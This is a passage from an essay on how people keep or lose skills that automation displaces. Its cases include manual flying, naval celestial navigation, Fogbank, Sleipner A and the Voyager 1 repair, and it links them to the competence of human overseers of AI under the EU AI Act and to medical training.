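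*Flightpath Management* (2022), non-binding guidance from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, counts problem-solving and keeping track of the aircraft as part of manual flying. It recommends that airlines let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand when conditions are suitable, and sometimes an entire flight. It advises against fixed monthly quotas unless scientific evidence supports them. It warns that exercises pilots know in advance may not reveal how skilled they are, and suggests surprise exercises, such as a visual approach from 20 miles out without the usual aids.

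The European regulator, EASA, is more cautious. Its *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025) asks airlines to assess carefully when pilots may practise manual flying on commercial flights. Some European airlines require full automation except at take-off and landing, while others encourage pilots to switch it off whenever possible below a certain height.

It is hard to tell whether the guidance has worked, because few people measure the skill. AviTrader's *Report reveals FAA currently failing to ensure manual flying skills* covers a 2016 government audit, which found that the FAA could not determine how often pilots flew manually. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) covers a survey of just over 20 airlines, 30 percent of which admitted to limited knowledge of their pilots' manual proficiency. Respondents said that less experienced pilots practised less,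 and that many airlines discouraged or banned practice on ordinary flights. Pilots also avoided practising because the airline's data monitoring might flag a slightly untidy approach. Airlines use that monitoring to make flights safer, but it also discourages pilots from practising a skill they may need in an emergency.

### Sailing by the stars again

A navigator can find a ship's position with a *sextant*, an instrument that measures the angle between the horizon and the sun or a star. For example, the noon sun is directly above the equator at an equinox, so if it stands 60 degrees above the horizon, the ship is 30 degrees north or south of the equator. Further measurements and an accurate clock give the longitude.

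The US Navy largely gave up celestial navigation once it had satellite navigation. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015) reports that the Navy's university training programme stopped teaching it in 2000 and the Naval Academy stopped in 2006. The Navy resumed training for ships' navigators in 2011 and brought the subject back to the Academy in 2015. Officers worried that an enemy could jam or hack GPS. The head of Navy training also told KCUR (2016) that easier electronic systems had led to less training, and that he wanted officers to understand the fundamentals.

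The Academy's new teaching took up three hours of a larger course. Ocean Navigator reported that students learned the theory but not how to use a sextant. The Navy's school in Newport gave officers 26 hours of instruction, including sextant practice.

Practice at sea was harder to restore. Since 2015 the Navy's rules have required every ship to do a full set of celestial navigation tasks each day. Walter O'Donnell, who supervises the Newport course for navigators, asked more than 1,000 of his students whether they had ever done the full set. Fewer than half had, according to a 2025 article in the naval journal *Proceedings* that Buppert quotes. Most admitted that it was the first part of the job they dropped when administrative work piled up. DVIDS's *Written in the Stars* describes one exception, an aircraft carrier whose crew practises every day.

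In 2022, the crew of another ship, the USS Essex, sailed for five days and more than 1,800 nautical miles without electronic navigation. The ship's navigator had first trained junior officers and enlisted sailors in theory and sextant work. GeoGarage's *Ships Must Practice Celestial Navigation* (2025) proposes the voyage as a model for training. For safety, a second team elsewhere on board tracked the ship's position electronically and kept it from the people steering by the stars (U.S. Navy's *Stars Guide Essex Home*). The navigators therefore had to commit to their own answer, but the second team could step in if it was dangerously wrong. Someone training people to check AI could easily copy this arrangement by having trainees judge a program before they see the AI's review of it.

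By 2026 the Navy had lengthened the Newport course from five weeks to seven. Students start with paper charts and manual methods before moving to electronic displays. O'Donnell wants them to be able to look at a display and say "that doesn't look right". The commander of the surface fleet has also ordered ships to practise celestial navigation on ocean crossings. The U.S. Department of War's *Graduates of Navy's Surface Navigation Course Steer Fleet* credits the longer course with a 17 percent rise in pass rates among enlisted sailors. Pass rates are weak evidence of how often graduates catch a faulty display at sea.

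In 2013, the minesweeper USS Guardian ran aground on a Philippine reef that a digital chart showed in the wrong place. The crew relied entirely on GPS and failed to heed lighthouses (HeraldNet's *Naval Academy students again learn to sail by the stars*). Celestial navigation alone would not have prevented the grounding, because a star sighting would have given the ship's position less precisely than GPS did and would not have corrected the chart. The crew needed the habit of comparing the display with what they could see from the bridge. Learning to use a sextant may build that habit, but nobody seems to have tested whether it does.

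### A material nobody could make

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people have not written down, often because they can't put it into words. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that designing nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge. They had interviewed dozens of current and retired staff of American weapons laboratories. Designers needed judgement to decide how far to trust a computer's predictions, and they acquired it over years of working with experienced colleagues. If a whole generation stopped designing and testing weapons, the know-how would disappear with the last designers. In that sense, people could "uninvent" the bomb, though others could later invent it again.

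MacKenzie and Spinardi supported this with the history of countries that copied the American atomic bomb. The first test came a little over two years after Los Alamos opened in 1943. The Soviet Union and Britain both took longer, even though Soviet scientists had a detailed description of the American design from spies and several British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. Some of that extra time went into producing plutonium, so the comparison overstates how much the missing know-how mattered.

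A better-documented case involves Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in the W76 warhead, which American submarines carry. Refurbishing these warheads required new Fogbank, but government auditors found in 2009 that the responsible agency no longer knew how to make it. The agency had kept few records in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had retired or left (Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts*).

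In March 2007 engineers thought they had a workable process, but the material failed its final tests. The agency made the work an emergency priority that September and failed again. It succeeded a year later, after spending another $69 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Fog of War*.

Los Alamos later explained the failures. One ingredient had originally contained an impurity that the finished material needed, but a modern purification step removed it. The original workers hadn't known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have told their successors, in writing or in person.

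Some observers think people made too much of the loss. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation blames bad management and points out that the auditors criticised the agency for failing to manage a known risk. A spokesman for the agency told the *Los Angeles Times* that it had not lost its crucial skills (*Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*). Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* concludes that the agency only had to give the work some emphasis.

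The critics are right that the loss was not permanent. The engineers who rebuilt the process were competent chemists and manufacturers, and they could test each attempt. But the lost knowledge is no less important if management was to blame, because better management in the 1980s would have meant keeping records and some of the people who knew the work. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) now describes preserving and sharing such knowledge as part of one division's job.

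### Sleipner A and the slide rule

In August 1991 the concrete base of Sleipner A, a Norwegian gas platform, sank in a fjord while workers were lowering it into the water for a test. Nobody died, but the loss was about $700 million.

The designers had used a program that divides a structure into small pieces and calculates the forces in each. The pieces were too large and badly shaped where several of the base's hollow cells met, so the program's figure for the *shear force*, which tends to slide one part of a wall past the next, was 47 percent too low. As a result, the designers made the walls too weak. Some of the steel reinforcement was also too short.

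An engineer can check such a result roughly by hand. Take a wall 4 metres wide, supported at both ends, with water 65 metres deep on one side and air on the other. (These are round numbers for illustration, not the platform's dimensions.) At that depth, the water presses on each square metre with a force of about 650 kilonewtons. On a strip of wall one metre high, the total is 650 × 4 = 2,600 kilonewtons, and each end has to carry half:

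650 × 4 / 2 = 1,300 kilonewtons

If the computer gave 690 kilonewtons for each end, nearly half the load would be missing. The engineer could see that something was wrong without knowing how the program worked.

After the accident, the engineers no longer trusted the computer analysis and had little time before the platform was due to deliver gas. According to Michael Collins and colleagues, who studied the failure, the engineers designed the replacement base with hand methods from the slide-rule era. By the time new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure and built most of it. The base was ready in 1993.

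### Repairing Voyager 1 from old documents

Voyager 1, a space probe that NASA launched in 1977, stopped sending readable data in November 2023. Its radio still worked, but the computer that prepares data for transmission kept repeating a meaningless pattern. A command took about 22.5 hours to reach the probe, and the reply took just as long.

In March 2024 the team sent a command that prompted this computer to try different parts of its program. The reply didn't look like normal data either, but an engineer who worked with NASA's antennas decoded it and found it contained a copy of the computer's entire memory. By comparing it with an earlier copy, the team traced the problem to a chip and found that about 3 percent of the memory was corrupted.

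The team could not replace the chip, and no free stretch of memory was large enough for all the code they had to move. They split the code, stored the pieces in different places and corrected every reference between them. The probe sent readable data about its own condition in April, and all four of its working science instruments were sending data again by June.

NASA said at the time that the team often has to consult decades-old documents by engineers who did not foresee today's problems, and then needs time to work out how a new command will affect the probe. The repair took seven months, during which scientists lost data, but the probe kept flying.

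### When documents are enough

Voyager's engineers could relearn what they needed from documents because they had months to do it, knew how to program and how spacecraft work, and could check their understanding against each reply from the probe. Fogbank's engineers had poor records, but they could make another batch and test it. An institution can let a skill lapse and rebuild it later if it keeps good records and some people with related training, can test its attempts, and can wait.

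A pilot with false airspeed readings may have less than a minute to respond. The manual contains the right procedure, but the pilot needs to have practised it beforehand. Sextant navigation depends less on prior practice. A textbook can cover the theory, and a ship on the open ocean usually has hours to spare, but a navigator still has to learn to take an accurate reading on a moving deck.

Having more time also helps less when nobody knows that something is wrong. Engineers knew that Voyager 1 had stopped sending data and that Fogbank had failed its tests. The designers of the first Sleipner base had years and could have used a textbook to estimate the force on a wall, but they still missed the error. People can use documents to investigate a problem, but someone must first suspect that there is one. To suspect a problem, they need a rough idea of the right answer, and they probably keep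 that ability only by working out answers themselves now and then.

The same applies to software. A programmer investigating a crash can look up an unfamiliar machine instruction in a few minutes, but Freund could not have learned from a manual that an extra half-second at login was worth investigating.

### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets rules for the competence of people who oversee *high-risk* AI systems, including those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a university place. Article 14 requires suppliers to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use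 these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border work is exempt.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the technical standards companies need in order to comply were late. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them until December 2027 for uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices. A broader duty to make sure staff know enough about AI took effect in February 2025, though later that year the Commission proposed weakening it.

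The Act leaves "necessary competence" largely undefined. It sets no examination, minimum amount of practice or interval for retesting. Airline pilots must pass regular simulator checks, yet their regulators still worry about skills that those checks miss. An employer could meet the Act's requirement on paper by sending an overseer on a course, without learning whether that person can still spot a wrong decision three years later. The high-risk rules will not cover most companies that use a coding agent to write ordinary software.

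### Work that people do without AI

Medical schools have long made students do work that experienced colleagues could do faster. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, suggest how to decide which of these tasks students should still do without AI. They sort tasks by what the learner and the AI can each do, and call some "non-negotiable", meaning that the student gets help from a human expert but not from an AI. Some of these tasks need ethical judgement or physical skill that AI lacks. Others may be well within an AI's abilities, but the student would lose too much by not learning to do them.

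Tsim and colleagues describe *mis-skilling* as a third danger, alongside deskilling and the failure to acquire a skill. A mis-skilled student has learned something wrong and mistakes it for competence. They cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed cases less accurately than those who saw none. The students' confidence also stopped reflecting whether they were right.

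School policies on AI range from bans to enthusiastic adoption, but Tsim and colleagues point out that such policies apply to everyone in a class. Students decide many times a day whether to open an AI tool, and the same task may be good practice for one student and routine for another. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey in which 85.5 percent of medical trainees already used AI tools, for purposes such as research or clinical decisions, while 97.1 percent had received no formal instruction in AI.

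A supervisor can often find out what a trainee has understood by asking. Tsim and colleagues mention a second-year resident whose AI-written patient note was flawless but who struggled to explain its reasoning. Asking takes a few minutes of an experienced doctor's time and doesn't require enforcing a ban. Tsim and colleagues' own proposal is still a theory, and nobody has yet shown that students trained this way become better at catching an AI's mistakes.

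At companies, practice without AI can depend on individuals. One engineer in Anthropic's 2025 survey occasionally chose not to give Claude a problem it could certainly solve, to stay sharp. This slows the company's work somewhat, and an engineer with a deadline has the same reason to skip practice as a naval officer with a pile of paperwork. The Navy's experience suggests that even a written rule won't be enough unless managers set aside time for practice and check that it happens.

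### Who will become an expert?

All of these measures depend on people still wanting to enter the profession. In mathematics, some may decide against it now that AI can prove theorems that experts had failed to prove.

Even a moderate fall in the number of newcomers could matter in small fields. Only a handful of people may be able to tell whether a formal statement in their specialty means what it should, and training another takes years. Libraries and proof files will preserve the theorems, as the documents preserved Voyager's design, but someone with the right training still has to read them. Universities have mostly hired young mathematicians to prove new theorems. If AI now does much of that work, universities that want to keep people who can read proofs may have to hire them to understand and question proofs they did not find.
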